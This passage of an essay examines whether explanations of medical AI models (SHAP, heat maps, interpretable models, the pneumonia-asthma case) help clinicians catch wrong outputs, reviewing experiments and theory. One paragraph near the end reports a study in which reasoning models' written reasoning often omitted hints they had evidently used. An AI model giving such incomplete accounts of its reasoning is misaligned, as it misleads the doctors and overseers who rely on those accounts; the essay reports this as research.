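However well a hospital has tested a model, its doctors have to act on one output at a time. Hatherley and colleagues list problems, taken from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, that arise when a doctor cannot see how a model reached its output. The doctor may not be justified in accepting the output, may fail to notice that it depends on bias or a spurious pattern, and may have no rational way to resolve a disagreement with it. Durán and Jongsma would say that evidence of reliability can justify accepting an output, but such evidence helps much less when the doctor disagrees with the output.

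### When doctor and model disagree

Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have a duty, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the systems'. But accuracy figures describe performance across many patients, not the single patient about whom a doctor and a system disagree. In the invented example below, a doctor and a model judge the same 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals. At each hospital, the model judges 850 patients correctly and the doctor 800.

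| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | 670 |
| Only the model right | 60 | 180 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 140 | 20 |

When the doctor and the model disagree, the model is right 86% of the time at hospital A and 58% of the time at hospital B. A hospital can find out which one it resembles by having doctors write down their own judgement before they see the model's. This is worth doing, but it would not identify the 130 patients at hospital B for whom deferring to the model is a mistake.

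An explanation sometimes can. In the earlier invented case, a model gave a patient a 22% risk of sepsis, and SHAP attributed 9 percentage points of that to a raised lactate. Suppose the doctor doubts that the patient has sepsis. She knows that he had a seizure an hour ago, which can raise lactate without any infection, and that the model has no input for seizures. She now has a specific reason to doubt this output. She can't simply subtract the 9 points, because a SHAP value is an average over many combinations of features, but she can repeat the lactate test. (To know that the model had no input for seizures, she needed its list of inputs, which comes from the development record.)

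The explanation helped because the doctor had information that the model lacked. Without such information, she gains much less. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) imagine a method that highlights the parts of a breast scan that led a model to classify a patient as high-risk. They argue that even if those parts look relevant, the highlighting gives a doctor little reason to accept the classification, particularly if she disagrees with it. Hatherley is also the lead author of the more hopeful 2026 paper, and the two are easier to reconcile if explanations are better at exposing a bad reason than at showing that a reason is good.

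In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept Ghassemi and colleagues' objection to heat maps, but argue that hospital records are different because each input has a clear meaning. If an explanation picks out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons.

Disagreement may also be the only time doctors want an explanation. Rich Caruana, a Microsoft researcher who has worked on medical prediction since the 1990s, told the North Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that many users never want to look at a model. He said they want something like a traffic light, and would click for more only if its output strongly conflicted with what they were about to do.

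### What an approximation is good for

Critics argue that post-hoc explanations cannot improve anyone's understanding because they only approximate a model, and Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold". Hatherley and colleagues reply that a doctor can understand a model in a functional sense if she can predict how its output would change with different inputs, and that she doesn't need a true account of the calculation to do this. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealised models help scientists understand the world despite being literally false. They also cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's predictions of a model's behaviour.

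The comparison with science is imperfect because a physicist who ignores friction knows roughly when friction will matter, whereas a doctor usually doesn't know where an explanation departs from the model. Cynthia Rudin makes this point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). She argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so one can trust neither the explanation nor the model. That is too strict, since doctors use many tests that are wrong more often. But they know how often those tests are wrong and for which patients, and vendors would have to supply the same information about explanations.

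An explanation needs to do more than agree with a model's outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race, and that the simple model may have picked it up because race correlates with age and criminal history. If so, changing only a defendant's race would leave the score the same, although the explanation implies that it would change. Functional understanding is therefore a demanding standard, because an explanation meets it only if changing the inputs it names has the effect it leads people to expect.

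Hatherley and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can improve doctors' decisions. In an experiment by Julian Senoner and others, radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they had heat maps as well as the model's output. If doctors make better decisions with explanations, it matters less whether the explanations are faithful. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made people rely on AI too much in some experiments and lowered the accuracy of human-AI teams in others. They claim only that explanations help under some conditions, and researchers still have to work out what those conditions are.

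Hatherley and colleagues next argue that an explanation of a model's output can be part of a doctor's evidence for her own decision, especially alongside an institutional explanation of how people designed and tested the model. They grant their critics' point that explaining why a model produced an output does not show that the output is true. They add that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. A manager might refuse to pay for new equipment because it threatens his position, but tell everyone that there is no money. If there really is no money, that justifies the refusal. They admit that this justification is a poor guide to what he will do next, because he would still refuse if money turned up. An unfaithful explanation has the same defect. If it attributes an alert to lactate when the model responded to something else, the doctor will wrongly expect the alert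 to stop once the lactate is normal.

In their most general argument, Hatherley and colleagues compare software with human experts. Experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and their explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence. Doctors rely on such explanations anyway, so it is unclear why they should hold software to a higher standard.

This shows that unfaithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation worthless. However, a radiologist who says "the edge of this nodule is irregular" gives a colleague something to check in the patient, whatever led her to look there. The colleague can also ask her what else she considered. A heat map makes no claim about the patient, so it is of little use if it is wrong about the model. London makes a similar comparison, using the opacity of human judgement to argue for testing both doctors and models.

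### Watching a model after its tests

Cinà and colleagues argue that rigorous clinical validation cannot by itself prevent a "loss of control", a phrase they use broadly to cover failures that nobody notices as well as doctors who merely carry out what a system recommends. After validation, a model's inputs may change, or it may treat some groups worse than others or turn out to depend on spurious correlations. Hospitals can also adopt software very quickly, so a fault could reach many patients. Users who can see the reasons for each prediction can notice odd ones and report them.

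Suppose a laboratory starts to report lactate in different units, so that a normal value of 1 appears as 9. A nurse who sees "lactate 9" as the main reason for an alert about a healthy-looking patient could report it that day, while an audit comparing alerts with outcomes might take months. An automatic check for impossible or unusual inputs would be even quicker and would not depend on anyone reading explanations. The case for explanations is stronger for faults that nobody thought to check for. But users still have to read the explanations, and if Caruana is right, they will mostly do so when they already disagree with the model.

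Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines, because users must understand the machines well enough to control the ways they can fail. This is a good reason to teach doctors about a model's weaknesses, but a weak reason to explain every output, since a radiographer learns how the machine fails in general and does not get a separate account of each image. Cinà and colleagues make a stronger argument about trials. Trials are slow and expensive, so developers can save time by using explanations to discard clinically implausible models first.

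The claims have become more cautious. In an earlier version under the same title, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and wrote that developers discard the vast majority of models because explanations show them to be implausible. The 2025 version calls it "a useful tool" and says developers "may" discard models this way.

### Models that people can read

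Rudin agrees that doctors should be able to see why a model gives a particular output, but thinks post-hoc explanation is the wrong way to do this. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to build models that people can understand directly. Depending on the field, such a model might be a short list of rules, a points score, or a model in which risk can only rise as some measurement rises. It needs no separate explanation because people can read what it computes.

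Rudin objects to black boxes because people can't easily find their mistakes or combine their outputs with outside information. COMPAS scores, for example, don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, if they know it was left out. She objects to post-hoc explanations because an explanation is a second model. If it matched the black box perfectly, a hospital could use it instead. As long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the two must differ somewhere, and anyone looking for a fault has two models to check. Rudin also fears that explanations make black boxes seem acceptable, so that developers don't try to build anything better.

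London warns that a preference for simpler models will harm patients, which assumes that simpler models are less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that they necessarily are. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

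These examples involve inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or a count of offences. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, although she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Her argument therefore applies more clearly to a sepsis score than to a model that reads X-rays. She has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but that is one researcher's experience. She suggests that companies selling a black box should at least have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that hospitals would know how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

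### The pneumonia model

The most famous example in this debate comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

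Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than average, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was very effective. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The rule-based system and logistic regression both learned the rule, but later accounts often attribute it to a neural network. London does this, as do Theunissen and Browning. The PHG Foundation's *Why explainable machine learning matters for health* (2024) even states that the researchers showed the problem in the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues only inferred that the networks had "certainly" learned the rule too. That is very plausible, but they report no test of it, such as switching asthma from "yes" to "no" in some records and seeing how the networks' predictions changed.

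No explanation of a neural network revealed the asthma rule. The researchers found it by training a readable model on the same data, which supports Rudin's position more than it supports post-hoc explanation. They knew how to fix the networks' treatment of asthma, for instance by removing that input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

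Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a more flexible readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up a separate contribution from each input, plus a few from pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + … + *f*(age, cancer) + …

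Anyone can plot each *f* as a graph and edit it. The model had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The comparison did not include a neural network, but earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-based system had missed the chest-pain pattern, and *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers believed the neural network had learned it. So it was reasonable to worry about what else was in the network, and even a readable model can miss part of what a black box has learned.

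London replies that the prediction was correct. Asthmatic patients were less likely to die *given the care that they received*, and a model with that information could help doctors find other patients who might benefit from more care. He thinks the mistake is to use the model for a question that can't be answered from the data. For example, suppose 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die at home, but only 8% die in intensive care. Of 1,000 patients, 950 go to intensive care, where 76 die, and 10 of the other 50 die at home. The death rate is 8.6%, so a model that predicts 8.6% is perfectly calibrated. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, all 1,000 go home and 200 die instead of 86.

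Testing the model on past patients at a second hospital would not reveal the danger if doctors there also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. London could reply that he wants trials, and a trial in which the model decided who went home would expose the problem, though it would harm some patients. His rule that hospitals should use models only for tested purposes would also have prevented the harm, but only if someone had noticed that "risk of death under current care" differs from "risk of death at home".

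Theunissen and Browning doubt that a post-hoc explanation would have helped. A ranking of features would have listed asthma as the main reason for the low prediction, which was what puzzled the doctors. It could not have included "aggressive care", because that was not an input. They are right that the ranking would not have solved the puzzle, but it could have drawn attention to it, because a doctor who reads that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk has good reason to ask why.

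The asthma pattern came from the care that patients had received. The model's 46 inputs covered medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and X-rays, but not treatment. A development record that stated this, and defined the outcome as death under usual care, would have given readers a reason not to use the model to decide who could stay at home. A table of how many patients with and without each condition went to intensive care would have shown the cause of the asthma pattern. It might also have confirmed or ruled out the suspicions about chest pain and lung disease before anyone trained a model. But without the rule, the researchers might not have thought to make such a table.

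The researchers needed no medical insight to spot another oddity in the same data. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape, and when they investigated, they found no recorded values between 40 and 120. The dataset used 0 for any heart rate that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal, which was the case for 91% of patients. The researchers would have known this from the start if they had had a proper description of the data.

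London adds that with detailed treatment data, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That works only if enough patients went without intensive care. In the invented example, 10 of the 50 such patients died, so their true death rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Doctors would also probably have kept the mildest cases out of intensive care, which would make staying at home look safer than it is. Caruana gave the North Carolina Medical Journal a more extreme case. If a hospital gives aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its data contain nothing about what happens without aspirin. No explanation method can recover that information from the model, but a record of the hospital's treatment policy would show that it is missing.

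### Where the two sides agree

Defenders of explanation want much of the same evidence as their opponents. Hatherley and colleagues want users to know how reliable a model is, what data its developers trained it on, and which unusual cases it handles badly. They also want hospitals to introduce models cautiously and monitor them afterwards. Cinà and colleagues write that explanation is no substitute for rigorous evaluation, which should happen by default. Caruana wants documentation of how often a model in use raises false alarms, misses cases and makes a difference. Rudin's alternative also depends on evidence about development, since she warns that trusting a medical model means trusting the database it was built from.

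On the other side, neither Ghassemi and colleagues nor Durán and Jongsma reject explanation methods altogether. Researchers still disagree about whether a doctor who already has good information about how a model was developed and tested will make better decisions if she also sees an explanation of each output. The asthma rule cannot settle this, because researchers found it by inspecting a model before any doctor had used the model on a patient.

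## Whether explanations show when a model is wrong

An explanation can help a doctor catch a wrong output only if it describes the model correctly and the doctor can tell from it that something is wrong. Computer scientists have tested whether explanations describe models correctly, often by applying explanation methods to models whose behaviour they already knew. Other researchers have tested whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations, though some of their experiments included no wrong outputs.

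### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP's arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand when a model has two inputs. Suppose a sepsis model uses only whether a patient's lactate is raised and whether the heart rate is fast. It predicts a risk of 2% for patients with neither sign, 6% for a fast heart rate alone, 10% for raised lactate alone and 30% for both. If the four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 12%. The prediction for a patient with both signs is 18 points above that average, and SHAP divides those 18 points between the two inputs.

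One explanation method fixes one input at the patient's value and averages the model's predictions over the other input. With lactate fixed at "raised", the average is 20%, halfway between 10% and 30%. With heart rate fixed at "fast", it is 18%. The method credits each input with the change in the average prediction when that input is fixed, and the credit depends on which input is fixed first.

| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to heart rate |
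|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 8 (from 12% to 20%) | 10 (from 20% to 30%) |
| Heart rate first | 12 (from 18% to 30%) | 6 (from 12% to 18%) |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

With *d* inputs, the value for input *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ*_S* [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the inputs in *S* have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*.

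The average SHAP computes depends on how it draws the remaining inputs. The usual version draws them from the whole population, whatever the values of the fixed inputs, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues explain in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). It may therefore run the model on a pregnant 90-year-old, and the SHAP values for real patients depend partly on the model's prediction for her. Suppose raised lactate and a fast heart rate always occurred together. A model that used only lactate and a model that used only heart rate could then give every real patient the same risk, but SHAP would attribute the predictions entirely to lactate for the first model and entirely to heart rate for the second.

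### Sanity checks on heat maps

An explanation should at least depend on the model it explains. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a heat map that stays the same cannot have been showing it. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly changed when the researchers randomized the layers nearest the output. These maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, and people found them convincing because they traced the outline of the object in the picture.

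Ordinary Grad-CAM, the method that medical studies use most, passed the test. The result is therefore a reason to reject particular methods and to test any new one. Hatherley and colleagues mention a more recent study in which explanation methods gave reassuring explanations of untrained models, so the problem extends beyond the two methods from 2018.

Passing this check shows only that the map depends on the model somehow. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and other colleagues trained image models to rely on artificial signals and tested whether explanations would reveal this fault to someone who did not know what the signal was. The methods they tried did poorly, especially with signals such as a blurred background, which has no particular location for a heat map to mark. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model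 relied on a signal when it did not.

Explanations are more useful to someone who already suspects a shortcut. If a radiologist thinks a model may be relying on the hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray, she can check whether the heat map highlights that corner. But the developers could test the same suspicion more directly by covering the stamp and running the model again.

Few developers seem to test their explanations this hard. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, most of which used Grad-CAM or a closely related method. By its classification, 27 studies evaluated the explanations only qualitatively, 12 relied on experts' opinions, and six compared the highlighted area with a reference marking. Two used ablation, removing something and measuring the effect. A dentist's agreement that a heat map marks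 the decayed tooth doesn't establish that the marked area affected the output.

### Importance without relevance

Even an accurate account of a model's arithmetic can mislead a doctor. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to adjust blood pressure readings for age.

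In an invented example, half the patients are 40, with a usual blood pressure of 120, and half are 70, with a usual pressure of 140. Risk depends only on how far a patient's pressure is above or below the usual for their age, so the model's score is the reading minus the usual pressure. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 140 scores zero, which is average. SHAP compares each input with the population average, which is 130 for blood pressure, and gives blood pressure +10 and age −10. In these data, 70-year-olds fall ill exactly as often as 40-year-olds, but a doctor would naturally read the −10 as meaning that being 70 lowers this patient's risk.

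Statisticians call age a suppressor variable here. It carries no information about the disease, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another input that does. Haufe and colleagues collect results showing that SHAP, LIME, gradients, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations assign importance to suppressors. A few methods correctly assign them none in simple examples, but those methods either cannot handle non-linear models or have done badly on non-linear data.

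SHAP's −10 correctly describes the model, which does subtract something for age and would predict less well if it couldn't. The mistake is to conclude that an important input must have something to do with the disease. But doctors have to draw that conclusion if they are to follow Cinà and colleagues' suggestion and judge whether the inputs in an explanation are sensible reasons for the output. An expert might then reject a good model because age appears to protect people. Since sound models also produce implausible explanations, such an explanation is weaker evidence that a model is wrong than it seems.

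A common test of explanations would not catch this. Researchers delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and call the explanation faithful if the model's performance drops. Deleting age would make the blood-pressure model worse, so an explanation that ranks age highly passes. Readable models have the same problem, as Haufe and colleagues point out, because a simple linear formula would also give age a negative weight. Someone who could read the whole formula might work out why, but only if they knew enough about the patients and the data to know that normal blood pressure rises with age.

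### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask what a person can learn about a model from the explanation of one output. They begin with the set of all models it might be, given what the person already knows, for example "some decision tree". Seeing the prediction for one patient rules out every tree that would have predicted something else and leaves a smaller set, *F*(predict). Seeing the explanation as well rules out the trees that would have had a different explanation, and leaves *F*(explain). The explanation is *informative* if

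*R*ₙ(*F*(explain)) < *R*ₙ(*F*(predict))

*R*ₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a set of functions is. To calculate it, one draws *n* random data points, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, finds the function in the set that best matches the labels, and averages the quality of the match over many repetitions. An uninformative explanation may rule out some models, but the rest can still fit random labels as well as the full set could.

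Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the person already knew. The main results apply to tables of measurements and not directly to images.

| Type of explanation | Not informative if one knows only that the model is | Informative if one knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how the output responds to a tiny change in each input | a differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1 | the gradient, and the rate at which it changes, both stay below fixed limits |
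| SHAP, in its usual version | a decision tree of any depth with outputs between −1 and 1 | the tree's depth has a fixed limit |
| Anchor: a rule under which most cases get the same label | a decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | the tree's depth has a fixed limit |
| Counterfactual: a changed case that gets the other label | a differentiable function | the output cannot change faster than a fixed rate |

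The SHAP results assume that the inputs vary continuously and that the software computes SHAP values exactly. The positive result for shallow trees also requires *n* to be large enough. A limit on the gradient alone does not make gradient explanations informative, because the gradient could still change abruptly at inputs very close to the patient's.

SHAP fails for deep trees because a patient's SHAP values depend only on the overall average prediction and on the predictions for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. If her lactate is 4.1372, almost nobody else has that value. A tree of unlimited depth could treat the few matching cases as exceptions, which would determine her SHAP values, and behave in any way for everyone else. A shallow tree doesn't have enough branches to do this.

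Günther and colleagues' conclusion that explanations of complex models are meaningless unless the developer provides further guarantees seems too strong for practice. A real sepsis model comes from fitting a particular algorithm to patients' data, and hardly anyone would think a bizarre tree with special exceptions as likely as an ordinary one. Someone with reasonable expectations like these could learn something from a SHAP value even where the explanation is uninformative under the theorem. But the expectations need a basis, which the developer could provide by disclosing the maximum depth of the trees or by guaranteeing that the explanation changes only slightly for patients within a stated distance of the patient being assessed. Both belong in the development record, so a hospital with a good record can learn more from the same explanation than a hospital without one.

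### What happens when clinicians see explanations

Explanations that are imperfect in theory might still help people in practice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they help when a model is badly wrong. In 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see heat maps as explanations of the predictions.

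Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model. The interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have done some harm, had no effect, or made up more than half the loss. A full recovery is therefore very unlikely, but a useful partial one is still possible.

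One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. To detect the bias from a heat map, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, recall that low bone density has no bearing on pneumonia, and infer that the model was responding to age. Because the ribs overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, the clinician could easily have mistaken the highlighted bone for lung.

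Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, obtained the most encouraging result. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one. All of them saw the same AI system's scores, and a random half also saw heat maps. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with the scores alone and 83.8% with heat maps, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). This measure averages the share of lesions found and the share of X-rays without lesions correctly judged clear.

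Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that they correctly judged about 68% of the clear X-rays to be clear without heat maps and 77% with them, or roughly four fewer false alarms per radiologist. Radiologists with heat maps agreed with the AI more often when it was right (82.1% against 72.4%), but they also overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8% against 57.7%).

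In their philosophical defence of explanations, Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may not expose a model's shortcuts, but argue that they still help people distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. They quote Senoner and colleagues' statement that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. That was true in Senoner and colleagues' second experiment, in which 48 factory workers inspected circuit boards, but the figures for radiologists suggest the opposite. The radiologists' figures are uncertain because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays.

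Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared radiologists with non-specialists, who were doctors in internal and emergency medicine. They showed 222 physicians eight cases with written diagnostic advice, and analysed six of them. For some cases, marks on the X-ray showed where the problem was. The marks raised accuracy by 5.66% among non-specialists (*p* = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (*p* = 0.120). A *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 in one group and above it in the other doesn't show that the groups differ, so we can't conclude that only non-specialists benefit. On the hardest case, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

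A more basic limitation is that all the advice was correct, so anything that made the doctors more likely to accept it, even a placebo explanation, would have improved their accuracy. The same applies to *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which also tested only correct advice and acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects. Other studies do not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted how patients with lung cancer would respond to treatment, and their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they received a model's predictions together with SHAP explanations. No physician saw the predictions alone, so the study cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from the explanations.

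*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared dermatologists' diagnoses with and without explanations of the AI's predictions. The 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only the predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heat maps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that showed similar cases, or used concepts that clinicians recognise, had better results in several studies. Ud Din and colleagues call this research methodologically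 fragile and rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, also considered explanations and clinicians' expertise, but found that the most consistent influences were whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI.

### Explanations in words

Recent experiments suggest that prose explanations from language models, which should be easier to understand than heat maps, mainly make people more willing to agree with a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance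 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a small benefit. Explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people did not reject wrong advice more often.

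Some language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be coherent and still leave out something that determined the answer, so it could mislead a doctor who takes it for a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) showed this in two models by adding hints at the answer to the questions. In cases where a model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are old now and the questions were not clinical, so the percentages may be quite different for a current medical system.

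### Why the results differ

Differences in how often the model was wrong account for much of the disagreement. Explanations often make people agree with a model more, which raises their accuracy if the model is usually right. In the radiologists' experiment, heat maps raised agreement by 9.7 points when the model was right and 6.9 points when it was wrong. If those increases held elsewhere and all mistakes were equally bad, the heat maps would do more good than harm with any model that was right more than about 42% of the time.

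The heat maps helped, but a hospital might get the same benefit by telling radiologists how accurate the AI is, which Senoner and colleagues did not do. On the published figures, the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, while the radiologists were right on about 35 without heat maps and 39 or 40 with them. The radiologists might have deferred to the AI more if they had known its accuracy. They would have had to be careful, because the AI missed two of the seven lesions and the average radiologist missed fewer than one. The experiment therefore shows that heat maps can help radiologists who have no information about a model's performance, but it does not show whether they would help those who have it.

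The share of wrong advice that people overruled is a better measure of whether explanations reveal mistakes.

| Who received the advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers (Senoner and colleagues) | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the factory workers clearly improved. Their heat maps marked where a circuit board seemed to differ from a faultless one, so a worker could look there and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks where a heat map points may find only a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a blood vessel. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had even less evidence, because they could not have told from a patient's lungs that the model was responding to age.

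Hanhart and Zohar describe an observational study of radiologists in three hospital departments that fits this pattern. In the department that read chest CT scans, radiologists could check an AI's unexplained mark by scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and looking at earlier scans. Radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand could do almost none of this, and they tended either to accept the AI's output without scrutiny or to ignore it. Independent evidence about the patient helped the CT radiologists, and a heat map is probably most useful when it leads a doctor to such evidence.

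Expertise made only a small difference to how much the heat maps helped. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with untrained people recruited online, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. They suggest another reason why explanations helped little in an earlier experiment, apparently Jabbour and colleagues'. Participants in that experiment saw biased models as well as good ones, which may have made them trust all the explanations less. If so, explanations helped more in other experiments partly because participants had not seen the AI fail.

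The likelihood ratio can combine the results of the technical tests and the experiments. An explanation that looks equally good for sound and flawed models has a ratio of 1, and one that looks different is little help if doctors overlook the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that heat maps look odd for 60% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. A doctor who always notices odd maps, and sees none, should raise her estimate of the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 69%. If she notices only one odd map in ten, she will see nothing odd with 99% of sound models and 94% of flawed ones, so seeing nothing odd should raise her estimate only to 51%. If she does notice an odd map, her estimate should fall from 50% to 14%. A vendor who advertises heat maps as a safety feature could measure these rates by planting known faults in a model and counting how many doctors spot them.

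### Finding faults before a model reaches patients

Developers can make better use of explanations than doctors can. Haufe and colleagues mention a well-known case in which explanation methods helped researchers discover that an image classifier was relying on a watermark. A developer who suspects this can look through hundreds of heat maps, delete the watermark from the images, and see whether the predictions change. The explanation only has to raise the suspicion, because the experiment provides the evidence. If the suspicion is wrong, perhaps because the method has given importance to a suppressor, the developer has lost only a few hours.

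The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment spent about ten seconds on each X-ray. A doctor at the bedside sees one heat map, cannot change the model, and may withhold treatment if she mistakenly concludes that the output is wrong. She also sees only the faults that affect her own patients. If developers find a fault first, they can correct it, or at least warn every hospital that uses the model.

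Developers who use explanations to search for shortcuts will still miss those that leave no recognisable mark, such as a difference in blur between two scanners. They can look for these by comparing the model's performance on images from each scanner, which requires a record of where every image came from.

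## What studies of prediction models must report, and what they do report

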